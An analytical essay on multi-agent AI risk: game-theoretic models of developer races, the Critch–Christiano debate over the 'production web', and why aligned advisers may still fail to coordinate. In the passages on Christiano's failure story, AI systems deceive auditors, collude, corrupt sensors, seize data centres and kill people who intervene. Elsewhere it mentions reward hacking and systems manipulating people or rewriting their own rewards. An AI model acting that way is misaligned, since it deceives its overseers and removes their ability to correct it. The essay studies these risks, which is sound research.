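Under the Pareto condition, the group's utility depends only on the members' utilities. Since everyone averages utility over a gamble's outcomes in the same way, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with positive weights. The theorem does not determine what those weights should be.

A race does not meet these conditions. In a prisoner's dilemma, two companies might get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Two companies stuck at mutual defection are not maximising any weighted sum of their utilities, because both would get more if both cooperated. Harsanyi's theorem therefore fits companies that have merged or signed an enforceable contract much better than it fits competitors.

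Under ideal conditions, a market of separate, self-interested traders can also maximise a weighted sum. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain this with the first welfare theorem of economics. If people can trade everything, including effects on third parties, and information is shared, trading costs nothing and nobody has market power, then voluntary trade leads to an outcome where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The market then maximises a sum in which each person's weight depends on what they owned at the start, and people who owned little get little weight.

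A market can therefore be misaligned with the public in two ways. Even in a perfect market, the weights may be unfair, though the second welfare theorem shows that society can correct this by redistributing what people own before they trade. Real markets are also missing some trades. For example, the landlords in the bill-paying case could not pay the two companies to keep testing until July, so their losses did not affect the release date.

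### What happens when members disagree about the facts

Harsanyi assumed all members agree on the probabilities. Critch (2017) dropped this assumption in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*. He considered two parties who share one AI system, know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In his example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green.

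If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If they instead tell it to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green, each sees a 90% chance of getting the cake and expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer this arrangement, which works like a bet. No robot that maximises a weighted sum of their payoffs with fixed weights would carry it out. Such a robot always gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below one third, always gives it to Alice if her weight is above two thirds, and always splits it if her weight is in between.

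The weights therefore have to change as the robot learns. Critch proved that an arrangement of this kind can be improved for both parties unless the system multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to what the system then observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the system multiplies her weight by 0.9 and his by 0.1. She then has 90% of the total weight and gets the cake. If the two parties hold the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's formula.

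Suppose two AI developers merged while disagreeing about how likely accidents were. If they struck the best possible bargain, the merged company would come to favour the aims of whichever partner had predicted accidents better. An outsider might think the company's goals had drifted, even though it was following the original agreement exactly. So even a group that cooperates perfectly need not have one fixed objective. Critch studied this problem because parties that cannot agree on how to share a system may build separate ones and race. He also notes that a system that ignores one party can still meet his condition for an optimal bargain, so the condition does not guarantee fairness.

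### When selfish moves climb one function

Competitors can behave as if they shared an objective even when they haven't agreed on one. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley described the conditions for this in a 1996 paper on what they called potential games. A game has a *potential* if some single function of all the players' choices changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes its choice. Any change that raises a player's own payoff therefore also raises the function. If the number of possible choices is finite, players who keep making such changes one at a time must eventually reach a Nash equilibrium.

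The prisoner's dilemma above has a potential. Only differences in the potential matter, so we can set it at 0 when both companies cooperate. If A defects, its payoff rises from 3 to 5, so the potential rises to 2. If B then defects too, B's payoff rises from 0 to 1, and the potential reaches 3. The result is the same if B moves first.

| | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total payoff | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
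| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Only A defects | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Only B defects | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The potential is highest at mutual defection, where the total payoff is lowest. To an outsider, the two companies would look like one system whose goal is mutual defection, although neither company wants that outcome.

The stag hunt in the previous section also has a potential. It is 0 if both companies wait until July, −1 if only one releases in March and 1 if both do. This function has two peaks, and the higher one is a joint March release, which both companies like less than waiting. But if they start by waiting and trust each other, they will keep waiting, which is the lower peak. An outsider who knew only the function and expected the companies to maximise it would wrongly predict a March release.

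The two-developer race, in which each developer chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, is a potential game too. With an alignment tax *t* and enmity *e*, its potential is

(*s*₁ + *s*₂)/2 − (*t*/2)(*s*₁² + *s*₂²) + (*t*/2)(2 − *e*)*s*₁*s*₂.

To check this, one can multiply out each developer's expected payoff. Every term that contains the developer's own safety level also appears in the potential, and the remaining terms don't change when it moves. If both developers choose the same level *s*, the potential reduces to

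*s* − (*te*/2)*s*².

This function peaks at *s* = 1/(*te*), the equilibrium found earlier. The developers' combined expected payoff, (2 − *e*)*s*, rises until full safety. With *t* = 2 and *e* = 1, the potential is 0 at full safety and 0.25 at a safety level of 0.5. In the earlier series of cuts, the first cut raises the potential to about 0.06, the second raises it to about 0.20, and later cuts bring it still closer to 0.25.

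If *t* × *e* is 1 or less, the potential is highest at full safety, and the race leads to what the developers jointly want. The industry looks like a misaligned optimiser only when the product is greater than 1, and even then it is misaligned with the developers' own interests. Neither function includes the public's losses, so a race could maximise both and still be bad for everyone else.

### A game with no potential

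Some competing industries do not maximise anything, even in this loose sense. Suppose a large company and a small one each choose between a March and a July release. The large company gains 1 if they release in the same month, because its advertising drowns out the small company. The small company gains 1 if they release in different months.

Suppose both plan to release in March. The small company gains 1 by moving to July, and the large one gains 1 by following it. The small company then gains 1 by moving back to March, and the large one gains 1 by following it. After four moves, both are back where they started. A potential would have to rise by the mover's gain at each move, so it would end up 4 higher for the same pair of release dates. This is impossible, so no potential exists. An inspector and a firm trying to avoid inspection can go through the same kind of cycle.

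Even the race's potential function depends on the developers being alike. If a rival's success bothered one developer more than the other, we would have to rescale one developer's payoffs before a single function could describe them both. Whether an industry can be modelled as one optimiser therefore depends on its payoffs, so we have to check each case. Stross's examples show that several industries can benefit from the same laws and roads, but not that their choices all increase a single function.

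### What the single-optimiser description hides

Where a potential function exists, describing an industry as a single optimiser can help predict what it will do, but is less useful for deciding how to change it. Developers can try to correct a misaligned AI system by retraining it. The potential function of a race, however, is not a goal that anyone holds or that appears in any company's plans. Replacing all the directors would leave it unchanged if the new ones faced the same payoffs, so anyone who wants a different result has to change the payoffs.

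In the prisoner's dilemma, a regulator could fine each company that defects. With a fine of 2.5, the potential is 0 if both cooperate, −0.5 if one defects and −2 if both do, so its peak moves to mutual cooperation. A fine of 1.5 is too small, because a company still gains by defecting if its rival cooperates, so the potential is highest when only one defects.

Payoffs also depend on what the players care about, so changing the aims of individual companies can help, though how much depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that always cooperates does not change its rival's behaviour. But if one developer in the race with *t* = 2 and *e* = 1 stopped caring who won, it would choose full safety, its rival would respond by raising its own safety level from 0.5 to 0.75, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to about 19%. Someone who modelled the industry as one system would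 have no reason to look for the company whose change of aims would help most.

Critch has a similar reason for not calling such processes agents. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he discusses social processes that continue whichever actors carry out their steps, such as the race to cut safety standards. He shows how one could define such a process as an agent that runs on other agents, much as a program runs on computers, but thinks this would cause "more confusion than it's worth". He wants researchers to look for the feedback that keeps a process going, such as competitive pressure, which is not located in any of the usual actors in stories about the future. He thinks describing the actors and describing the process are as compatible as chemistry and biology are in describing the human body. But the first suggests giving every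 actor strong preferences against a catastrophe, while the second suggests reducing the pressure on all of them. He thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary.

### A chain of incomplete contracts

Another way to connect the two models is to treat the company as a link between the public and the AI system. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, compare AI alignment to the problem of writing a contract. An ideal contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every situation. Real contracts never do, because the people who write them can't foresee everything, precision costs money, and courts can't verify some of what matters.

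Designers of AI systems face the same difficulties when they specify a reward. OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle the targets that earned points instead of finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider such gaps between the specified reward and the intended goal routine and largely unavoidable.

Incomplete contracts between people still work because laws and customs fill the gaps. A worker paid for each box she carries across a room will walk around a vase in her way, even if her contract does not mention vases. She knows that she could be charged for breaking it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will have to let AI systems draw on outside norms in a similar way. They do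 not recommend building in a fixed list of values, since a complete list, like a complete contract, would be impossible to write.

A company is a principal when it deploys an AI system, but it is also an agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe Google as an artificial agent that responds to public values through its employees' ethics and the reactions of its customers, advertisers and investors. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) reports Hadfield's later suggestion that the principal-agent problem underlies everything from employment to democracy. This gives a chain in which voters delegate to legislators, who set rules for companies, which give objectives to AI systems. The bill-paying case had gaps at two links, because the law let the companies release systems they had hardly tested, and the ratings used in training did not penalise a summary for leaving out bad news.

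The single-system model covers the last link of the chain, while the multi-agent model covers what happens higher up, where one set of rules governs several companies whose payoffs depend on one another. A result from contract theory shows why competition makes the gaps at that level more dangerous. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom found in 1991 that a strong reward for a task that is easy to measure can draw effort away from one that is hard to measure. It may therefore be better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to tie their pay to pupils' test scores. In a race, companies get a large reward for releasing early, which everyone can see, and a much smaller one for careful testing, which customers can hardly judge. If better measures of safety are not available, reducing the reward for releasing first might do more good than adding another safety rule.

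The links also differ in how much the agent can influence its own instructions. Designers do not normally bargain with an AI system over its reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system "strongly strategic" if it could rewrite its reward function or manipulate people to get its way, and treat this as a speculative case. Companies routinely behave this way when they lobby the governments that regulate them. A legislature that tries to close a gap in the rules for AI developers may therefore meet more resistance than an engineer who corrects a reward function.

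Aligning an AI system with the company that owns it can also make the company's own misalignment with society matter more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a Google system that labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. They ask whether a photo-tagging system should be rewarded not only for correct labels but also for the wider results its owner cares about, such as advertising revenue, recruitment and good publicity. Economists call the corresponding solution for human agents "selling the firm to the agent". A system that shared the company's whole objective might avoid offensive labels because they would damage the business. But if that objective included beating a rival to market, the system would pursue that too.

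## Could obedient AI systems in competition still bring about disaster?

The race models concern developers who are still building AI. A different danger could arise later, once companies in every industry rely on AI systems that do roughly what their owners ask. Critch described this danger on 31 March 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, and Christiano challenged him in the comments. They disagreed about whether competition could destroy humanity by itself or only by leading companies to accept badly aligned systems.

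### The production web, step by step

In Critch's story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies turn it into management software that analyzes a company's cash flow, workflows and internal messages to recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them and even settle some conflicts. It spreads to nearly every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive. Companies that automate less begin to fall behind.

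The most automated companies negotiate faster than the others, so they increasingly trade among themselves. Suppliers of materials, builders, property companies and utilities join with manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that can run without input from outside companies. One member develops software that can do engineering work, including improving the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

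At first people benefit, because the web sells them many goods at very low prices. But human-run banks are too slow for the automated companies, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they need for audits. Even the boards can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The courts do little to stop the companies, because they look for harm to consumers, and consumers are paying low prices. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, the factories are too well defended, and too closely tied to people's basic needs, to shut down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines do not need, gradually run out.

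Critch says that each company's objective could "loosely" be described as maximising production in its industry, but that the companies' true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters, which their makers tuned for productive business practices in the early days of the software boom. Much of the later argument depends on this second description, which makes it doubtful that the systems are obedient at all.

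### What stays the same when the details change

Critch tells the story four times, giving different steps to different actors.

| Version | What companies automate first | What happens to oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | Companies abandon banks, and regulators lose track of them |
| 1b | Software engineering | The same as in 1a |
| 1c | Management | Banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and the others relax theirs |
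| 1d | Bargaining, by organisations that run on software | The organisations win people over with free houses and food, and governments react slowly |

Version 1d takes little more than a year. A company releases free bargaining software to promote its digital currency, and within 150 days automated organisations have deals with almost every major company. By the second year, three of these organisations are covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. They avoid fighting one another by dividing the planet into three sectors.

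In every version, automation increases, people lose control, and humanity eventually dies out. Critch attributes this to the competitive pressure to produce. The versions differ in whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and in whether banks automate or lose their customers to a faster alternative, but the companies that act without waiting for people always win.

Critch calls this kind of process a *robust agent-agnostic process*, and his example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front picks the route, and people change places along the way. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to hold that friend back. Critch suspects that aligning or shutting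 down one system or company would likewise not stop the production web, and might even be harder than changing how companies compete.

A robust process probably has a *control loop*, feedback that corrects departures from its course, as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. In the production web, a company that slows down to consult people loses business to faster rivals, so it must speed up again or shrink. Someone who knows about this loop can predict that machines will replace people without knowing which job or country will go first. The prediction fails if consulting people costs a company very little, or if customers and governments penalise companies that don't do it.

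Some of these processes are beneficial. Critch endorses a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for market-like competition to find better ways of regulating AI. He also recommends studying high-reliability organisations, whose routines are just as robust but keep people safe.

His other example of a dangerous process is a "flash war". Two countries each build an AI system to monitor the other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening. In one version it retaliates automatically, and in another its false report leads people to follow their orders to retaliate. Everyone dies in both versions. A more accurate system would make the accident less likely, but a false alarm is fatal only because both countries rely on threats of massive retaliation. The system is not misaligned in Christiano's sense,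 because it was trying to detect attacks and failed.

### Why would the shareholders lose everything?

Christiano asked why any company would maximise production if its systems served its shareholders. He agreed that competition would make companies produce a lot and reinvest most of what they earned, but argued that an aligned company could do the same. It could automate fully, join the web of trade and work as efficiently as its rivals, then use the proceeds as its shareholders wished. He expected that if food and oxygen ran desperately short, aligned systems would work as hard to secure them as the systems in the story work to build factories.

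He also asked why an aligned automated chief executive would not just explain to the board where things were heading. Critch answered that the system and the board do meet at first, and the directors use these check-ins to correct its course. Later the directors find that the check-ins slow the company down, so they tell the system to act without consulting them. The system may warn them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead anyway. All the boards wish the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, and Critch points to antitrust law as one obstacle. The check-ins play the same role here as the four months of testing in the bill-paying case.

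Critch considered this automated chief executive highly, though not perfectly, aligned. Christiano replied that a system is "a paradigm example of being misaligned" if it keeps its board happy from one decision to the next while drifting further and further from what the board really wants. He said the same of a system that does good things only when someone can check, while understanding that its other actions will lead to its owners' deaths. He regarded both as central cases of what alignment research tries to prevent.

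An honest AI system told to skip board meetings would make more mistakes, because it would have to guess what the directors wanted, but it would call them as soon as it learned that the water supply was failing. A system that aimed only to pass inspections would take advantage of their absence. Competition explains why the board stopped meeting, but not why nobody warned the directors. One commenter suggested that Critch and Christiano were imagining different check-ins. If a single team could correct the system in a couple of days, it could not have been badly misaligned, but it must have been if the correction took a large share of the effort that had gone into training it.

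Critch's story would be stronger if the directors received a warning and carried on. A board could reason that leaving the production web would hardly slow the loss of farmland and water, much as firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues race at an expected loss. This version requires no disobedient system, but it works only if no board can protect its own shareholders separately and governments fail to act on the same warning. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, argued that honest AI advisers would prompt the major governments to act.

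AI systems also cannot warn of a danger they fail to detect. Another commenter proposed a version of the flash war in which leaders wrongly believe that their AI systems are excellent military strategists. The systems are mostly aligned and recommend hair-trigger threats in good faith. Both sides accept the advice, and the resulting war moves too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman thought leaders were unlikely to delegate so completely to systems that were so bad at forecasting. The commenter was less sure, since leaders might assume that a system that beat them at many other tasks was good at this one too. This scenario is a better example of disaster through obedient systems than the production web, because the systems are trying to help and fail through incompetence.

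A third commenter pointed out that companies generally try to raise their share price, which isn't the same as benefiting their shareholders. A company might raise its share price by polluting the town where a shareholder lives, or by destroying a rival in which she also owns shares. An AI system that faithfully pursued the share price would then be aligned with the company but not with the shareholder.

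And many people own no shares in anything. Christiano's objection explains why obedient systems would look after their owners, but they could secure water for the owners while everyone else's supply ran dry. In the terms used earlier, such systems would be aligned but not socially aligned. The result would be a disaster, though not the extinction that Critch describes, and making the systems more obedient would not prevent it.

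### Is alignment a threshold or a degree?

Critch thought part of the disagreement came from the word "aligned". In his view, Christiano treated alignment as something a system either has or lacks, while Critch treated it as a matter of degree. He considered it unsafe to treat a number very close to 1 as if it were exactly 1, because 1 to the millionth power is still 1, but 0.9999 to the millionth power is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is effectively zero.

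Suppose that each decision in the production web preserves 99.99% of the alignment left after the previous one. If the losses multiply and nobody corrects them, about 90% would remain after 1,000 decisions, 37% after 10,000, and less than 0.005% after 100,000. If a check-in after every 1,000 decisions restored full alignment, the level would never fall below about 90%. Critch's calculation therefore depends on the boards' decision to stop checking.

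Critch wondered whether Christiano believed that systems that start out sufficiently well aligned tend to correct themselves and become perfectly aligned. Critch doubted that many systems would start close enough for that, or that anyone could say how close was enough without considering how the system's owners were bargaining with everyone else.

Christiano did not object to treating alignment as a matter of degree, but he argued that the systems in the story would be very poorly aligned, because they know they could do much better for their principals and don't care. He held that the story is dangerous exactly to the extent that the systems are misaligned.

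A threshold does matter elsewhere in Critch's argument, when a company decides whether to deploy a system. He expected companies to deploy a system once it was reliable enough to maintain or improve their competitive position. It may have to be far more reliable than that before it can safely join an economy on which everyone's survival depends. Christiano similarly worried that commercial incentives might not lead to safe levels of alignment, because people would be reasonably happy with systems that seemed to do a good job and passed the best available audits.

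Critch and Christiano both expected companies to deploy systems that are not aligned well enough. Critch called this a bargaining failure among the boards, because each board would prefer that all of them keep up the check-ins. Christiano called it an alignment failure, because a system that still tried to serve the board after the check-ins ended would not cause the disaster. Both can be right if a failure is defined by what would have prevented the harm, since either an agreement among the boards or better-aligned systems could have done so.

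### Does competition weed out human values?

Critch also made a broader argument that doesn't depend on any AI system deceiving its owner. He argued that actors who seek only to acquire more resources tend to outcompete actors who want something else, such as good relationships between people and their children. If so, competition would gradually give control of the world to actors who have no use for people.

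Christiano answered with an example in which the average investor saves 99% of their income, while one person saves only 95% and spends the rest on things they value. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he said, that person's share of the world's wealth will have fallen by about half.

The exact figure depends on how saving affects growth. The simplest assumption is that everyone earns the same return and that wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction saved. If average wealth grows by a factor of *G*, the 95% saver's wealth grows by *G* to the power of 0.95/0.99. Their share is then multiplied by

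*G*^(0.95/0.99) ÷ *G* = *G*^(−0.04/0.99).

With *G* = 10,000, this equals 0.69, so the share falls by about a third instead of a half. It would not fall by half until the economy had grown about 28 million-fold. Christiano's point survives the correction and even gets a little stronger. The same formula gives the results for people who save less:

| Fraction saved | What remains of the original share | Growth in the saver's own wealth |
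|---|---|---|
| 95% | 69% | about 6,900-fold |
| 90% | 43% | about 4,300-fold |
| 50% | 1% | about 105-fold |
| 25% | 0.1% | about 10-fold |

Christiano put the global savings rate at only about 25%. If automated companies saved 99% while people kept to that rate, people would end up ten times as rich but with a thousandth of their original share of the world's wealth. Their safety would then depend on whether the world's new owners respected their property. Christiano thought competition over savings was most likely to do harm through insecure property rights, a race to claim resources in space, or war between blocs that save at different rates. He also noted that taxes usually move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than the small differences in his example would move the other way.

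He is optimistic because he thinks keeping people safe and comfortable would take only a small fraction of a fast-growing economy. This is plausible for someone who owns part of that economy. But people who live on wages have little to invest and could not save 95% of their income. If machines took their jobs, they would depend on tax-funded support or gifts, however cheap it became to support them.

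Critch agreed that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run, but he worried about small advantages early on. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one of them, a group that puts efficient business ahead of those values emerges so gradually that the leaders of the two cultures never see a reason to meet and restrain it. The group's automated companies make its country more productive, until that country begins to dominate or threaten the other. By then the first country's leaders have too little power to stop the group, and the rival country lets a similar group grow to keep up.

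In this version, the AI systems serve their principals faithfully, but the principals no longer care enough about human survival. Better alignment in the thin sense would not help, so this is Critch's clearest example of disaster through obedient systems. He estimated a chance of at least 10% that a race of this general kind, between two or more cultures, would cause involuntary human extinction this century. His figure for a single power taking over the world was at most about 3%. These were personal judgements, and he said that both had fallen considerably over the previous three years.

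Christiano asked why the efficiency-minded group would get ahead, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest nearly everything they have and spend the proceeds later. They would still fall behind, however, if they saved as much as everyone else but earned a lower return. If careful supervision of their AI systems reduced their rate of return by a tenth, they would have 40% of their original share left after 10,000-fold growth. If supervision halved the rate, they would have only 1% left.

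This cost is an alignment tax, so the result again depends on both models. Christiano thought the difficulty of aligning individual systems was the only large cost of preserving human values, and that researchers could best reduce it by working on alignment directly. Critch thought coordination would also be costly, because the two cultures in his example could agree to restrain the efficiency-minded group only if they were good enough at bargaining.

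While trying to work out what Critch had in mind, Christiano brought up a suggestion by Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, that groups whose members share the same values might outcompete mixed groups because they coordinate more easily. For example, if the people who produce research and the people who use it want different things, the producers may restrict access while they bargain over terms. A community with shared values can pass the research around freely and make faster progress.

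Critch accepted this as an important part of his story. He thought the parts of each culture devoted to production would cooperate so well that they would overwhelm the cultures they came from. Christiano did not see why they would cooperate so well. He argued that competition would eliminate American companies that gave their manufacturing secrets to Chinese competitors, because companies that sold their secrets would do better. The members of the production web compete with one another, so they lack the shared goal that gives Dai's groups their advantage.

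In reply, Critch pointed out that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained. He feared that the parts of a company that were best at bargaining would be those that competition had selected for speed and simplicity, and that these would be less aligned with human survival. Agreeing on how much to produce is easier than agreeing on how to protect everything people care about. The three organisations that divide the planet in version 1d fit this idea, since they successfully bargain over territory but never over keeping people alive. But a fictional example cannot show that real bargaining would go this way. Christiano asked for a concrete case in which rival producers cooperate better than their countries do, and his request went largely unmet.

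### Christiano's version of the same ending

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021), which he had written some months before. The story broadly resembles the production web. AI systems run factories, design weapons, manage investments and build more AI systems. People soon understand so little of this that they can judge the systems only by results, such as whether investors get paid and whether cities stay safe in war games.

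After early failures, developers learn to measure results more carefully. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that does not exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city on condition that the enemy also corrupts the city's communications so that everything appears fine. The developers respond by penalising systems when a fraud comes to light later, and by adding more cameras, more sensors and a second layer of auditors to check the first. These measures work for years, and the systems learn to avoid anything that people might eventually recognise as a problem.

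But the machines also build and maintain the sensors, and people gradually become unable to tell a real warning from a false one. The systems have only ever tried to make sure that nothing looks wrong, and in the end they do this by breaking into the sensors, seizing the data centres and replacing the training data with permanently good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, which leaves people dead or powerless while every report still looks perfect.

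When Critch asked which machines in the story were misaligned, Christiano answered that all of them were. Each was looking for plans that people would approve of in hindsight, and none was trying to get people what they wanted. He stressed that the failure did not come from interactions among machines that were trying to help. For example, the system that prepares a false financial report words it to mislead an auditor, although it can predict that its owner will object on learning the truth. Many systems may take part in such a fraud, but changing what the individual systems are trying to do can still prevent it.

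Competition is still important in his story. For a long time, people understand enough to shut the new factories down, or to leave them idle while experts investigate. No country will do this alone because it would fall behind militarily, and the American government's first priority is to keep pace with China. Christiano later said that people could have avoided the ending by learning how to build aligned systems, making deals in advance, having wiser people run their institutions, or having a strong and competent world government.

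The story also bears on whether people could rely on supervision instead of alignment. One commenter on Critch's post suggested that this was the real disagreement between Critch and Christiano. Critch seemed to think that good institutions and less competitive pressure could keep slightly misaligned systems in check, while Christiano thought it was nearly always easier to fix the systems. In Christiano's story, people try supervision, and it works until the supervising machines become part of the problem. He was describing a case in which alignment is harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, perhaps at the 10th to 20th percentile on each count, rather than making a forecast. He thought a real society might well fall into disorder much earlier.

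Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who reviewed both stories, found them very similar. He thought they differed mainly in that Critch's presents the disaster as a failure of coordination and Christiano's as a failure of alignment. He argued that neither story would be very plausible if either failure were absent or much less severe, and Critch agreed. Shah's argument fits the production web and Christiano's story, where honest systems would have warned people in time and a joint slowdown would have let them investigate. It fits the story of the two cultures less well, because there the systems already do what their principals want.

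### What each side conceded

Christiano accepted that the ability to reach deals is critical in almost any story about human extinction, and that AI could make deals easier or harder to reach. He agreed that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining, and he thought AI creates or worsens many threats to human survival besides misaligned systems. But he still believed that aligning each system with its principal would be enough to prevent the production web.

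Critch had described the companies in his story as "imperfectly aligned" but was happy to call them misaligned. He granted that boards would be less tempted to trade alignment away if it were cheaper and easier, and that having better alignment techniques at any given date would be good. He did not believe that cooperation was the whole problem, and said the closest he came to that view was that "failing to cooperate on alignment is the problem".

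Critch and Christiano could not agree on how alignment research affects when companies deploy their systems. Critch had argued in an earlier discussion that reliability largely determines when companies deploy a new technology. If so, alignment research could lead companies to deploy sooner and undo some of its own benefit. Christiano objected that the companies in the production web adopt less reliable systems because they are more capable. Critch replied that companies wait only until a system is reliable enough to serve their own interests, and then compete on other things. They left the question open, partly because, as Critch noted, confidentiality agreements cover much of what companies plan.

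## Could aligned AI systems solve the coordination problem for their owners?

Suppose alignment research succeeds, and every company and government has an AI system that tries to do what its owner wants. The owners would still compete, but they would have better advisers and negotiators than anyone has today. If these systems could persuade their owners not to race, aligning each system would largely solve the multi-agent problem too.

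### The case for putting the single system first

Carl Shulman and Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, both argued along these lines in the 2021 discussion of Critch's production web.

Shulman first argued that only a few governments would need to agree. He put the combined economies of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion and China's at more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. The AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. These governments regulate companies and have invaded small countries over matters much less serious than human extinction, and have so far avoided a nuclear war with one another. If their AI advisers were honest, each leader would learn that an unregulated race was likely to kill everyone in the country, including the leader. Governments could then restrain their own companies and bargain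 with one another. They could also accept a large alignment tax and still stay ahead of smaller countries. Shulman expected leaders to treat the danger more like nuclear war than climate change, because their own lives would be at stake.

The argument holds only if the advisers are honest and can foresee the disaster, and the leaders believe them. The leaders must also be few enough to bargain and strong enough to make everyone else comply. Shulman allowed that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He also said the situation could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers before those powers could stop them.

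Critch wanted researchers to learn how to build AI systems that are good at striking deals, because competition might otherwise push every company towards less aligned systems. Kosoy saw merit in this, but pointed out that someone who already has an aligned system can ask it to design a cooperative one. She added that uncooperative systems would have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they saw even a small chance that others would do the same.

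Kosoy's small chance is enough only if systems can inspect one another very reliably, as the prisoner's dilemma between the bill-paying companies shows. Each company gets 3 if both wait until July and 2 if both release in March, and a company that waits alone gets 0. Suppose one company's system waits only when it can verify that its rival's system follows the same rule. It gets 3 against a system like itself and 2 against any other, while an ordinary system always gets 2. Switching to the rule therefore loses nothing and may gain 1. But if the rival fakes the rule, the cooperative system waits alone and gets 0 instead of 2. If a tenth of rivals follow the rule, switching is worthwhile only if fewer than about one in 18 of the rest can fake it.

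She also suspected that aligned systems would need a significant head start over unaligned ones, because making a system safe will probably always put it at some competitive disadvantage. She called it plausible but not certain that the problem of cooperation would reduce to the problem of aligning a single system, and wanted more research on the question.

### Loyal systems that bargain badly

An AI adviser can be loyal and still be wrong. A commenter described to Shulman a version of the flash war in which loyal military systems made bad forecasts. Shulman doubted that leaders would trust such systems with their defences.

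The commenter answered that leaders may be able to judge how well their systems bargain only if researchers have already built realistic tests. Such tests would come from the research on cooperation that Shulman thought could wait. Competition would also tempt leaders to deploy the systems before anyone had tested them. And a right to take back control might not help once a war had begun, because leaders might think their systems could fight it better than they could themselves.

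The dispute is partly about which skills AI systems develop first. A system excellent at logistics and engineering but poor at predicting a rival's resolve would be dangerous. If forecasting improves along with everything else, Shulman's reply is much stronger.

### Why skilled bargainers can still end up fighting

Better judgement would not remove every obstacle to coordination. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational states can go to war because they have private information or because they cannot commit to keeping a deal.

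Two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 100. A war would cost each of them 10, so some peaceful divisions would leave both better off than fighting. B may be weak, with a 30% chance of winning, or strong, with a 60% chance. War is therefore worth 30 − 10 = 20 to a weak B and 60 − 10 = 50 to a strong one. B knows which it is, but A knows only that there is a 40% chance that B is strong. A can make one offer, and B fights if war is worth more to it than the offer.

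| A's offer to B | A's result if B is weak | A's result if B is strong | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80, in peace | 30, after a war | 60 |
| 50 | 50, in peace | 50, in peace | 50 |

A does better on average by offering 20, even though this brings a 40% risk of war. If A knew B's strength, it would offer just enough for B to accept, and there would be no war. B can't solve the problem by saying it is strong, because a weak B would say the same to get 50.

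Aligned advisers would not necessarily help, because B's system is loyal to B. It would tell B the truth about B's strength but keep it from A, or bluff if B wanted it to. AI could help by making inspection easier, or by letting B prove its strength without revealing how its weapons work. But then the remedy would be a way for rivals to trust each other's systems as well as their own.

Now suppose both states know B is weak today but will be strong next year, when its automated factories open. If A attacks now, it can expect 70 − 10 = 60. If it waits, B will be able to insist on 50, leaving A with 50. Both would do better with a lasting division of 70 for A and 30 for B than with war today. But next year B could get 50 by fighting, so A can't rely on B's promise to accept 30 unless something can hold B to it. A's adviser could understand all this perfectly and still recommend an attack. Rapid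 progress in AI is likely to cause sudden shifts in power like this one.

Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, adds a difficulty that would remain even if both sides knew each other's strength. Suppose two systems can settle a dispute by giving their owners either 70 and 40, or 50 each. If one system seeks the largest total and the other seeks equal shares, the first will insist on 70 and 40 and the second on 50 each. If neither gives way, both owners may lose everything.

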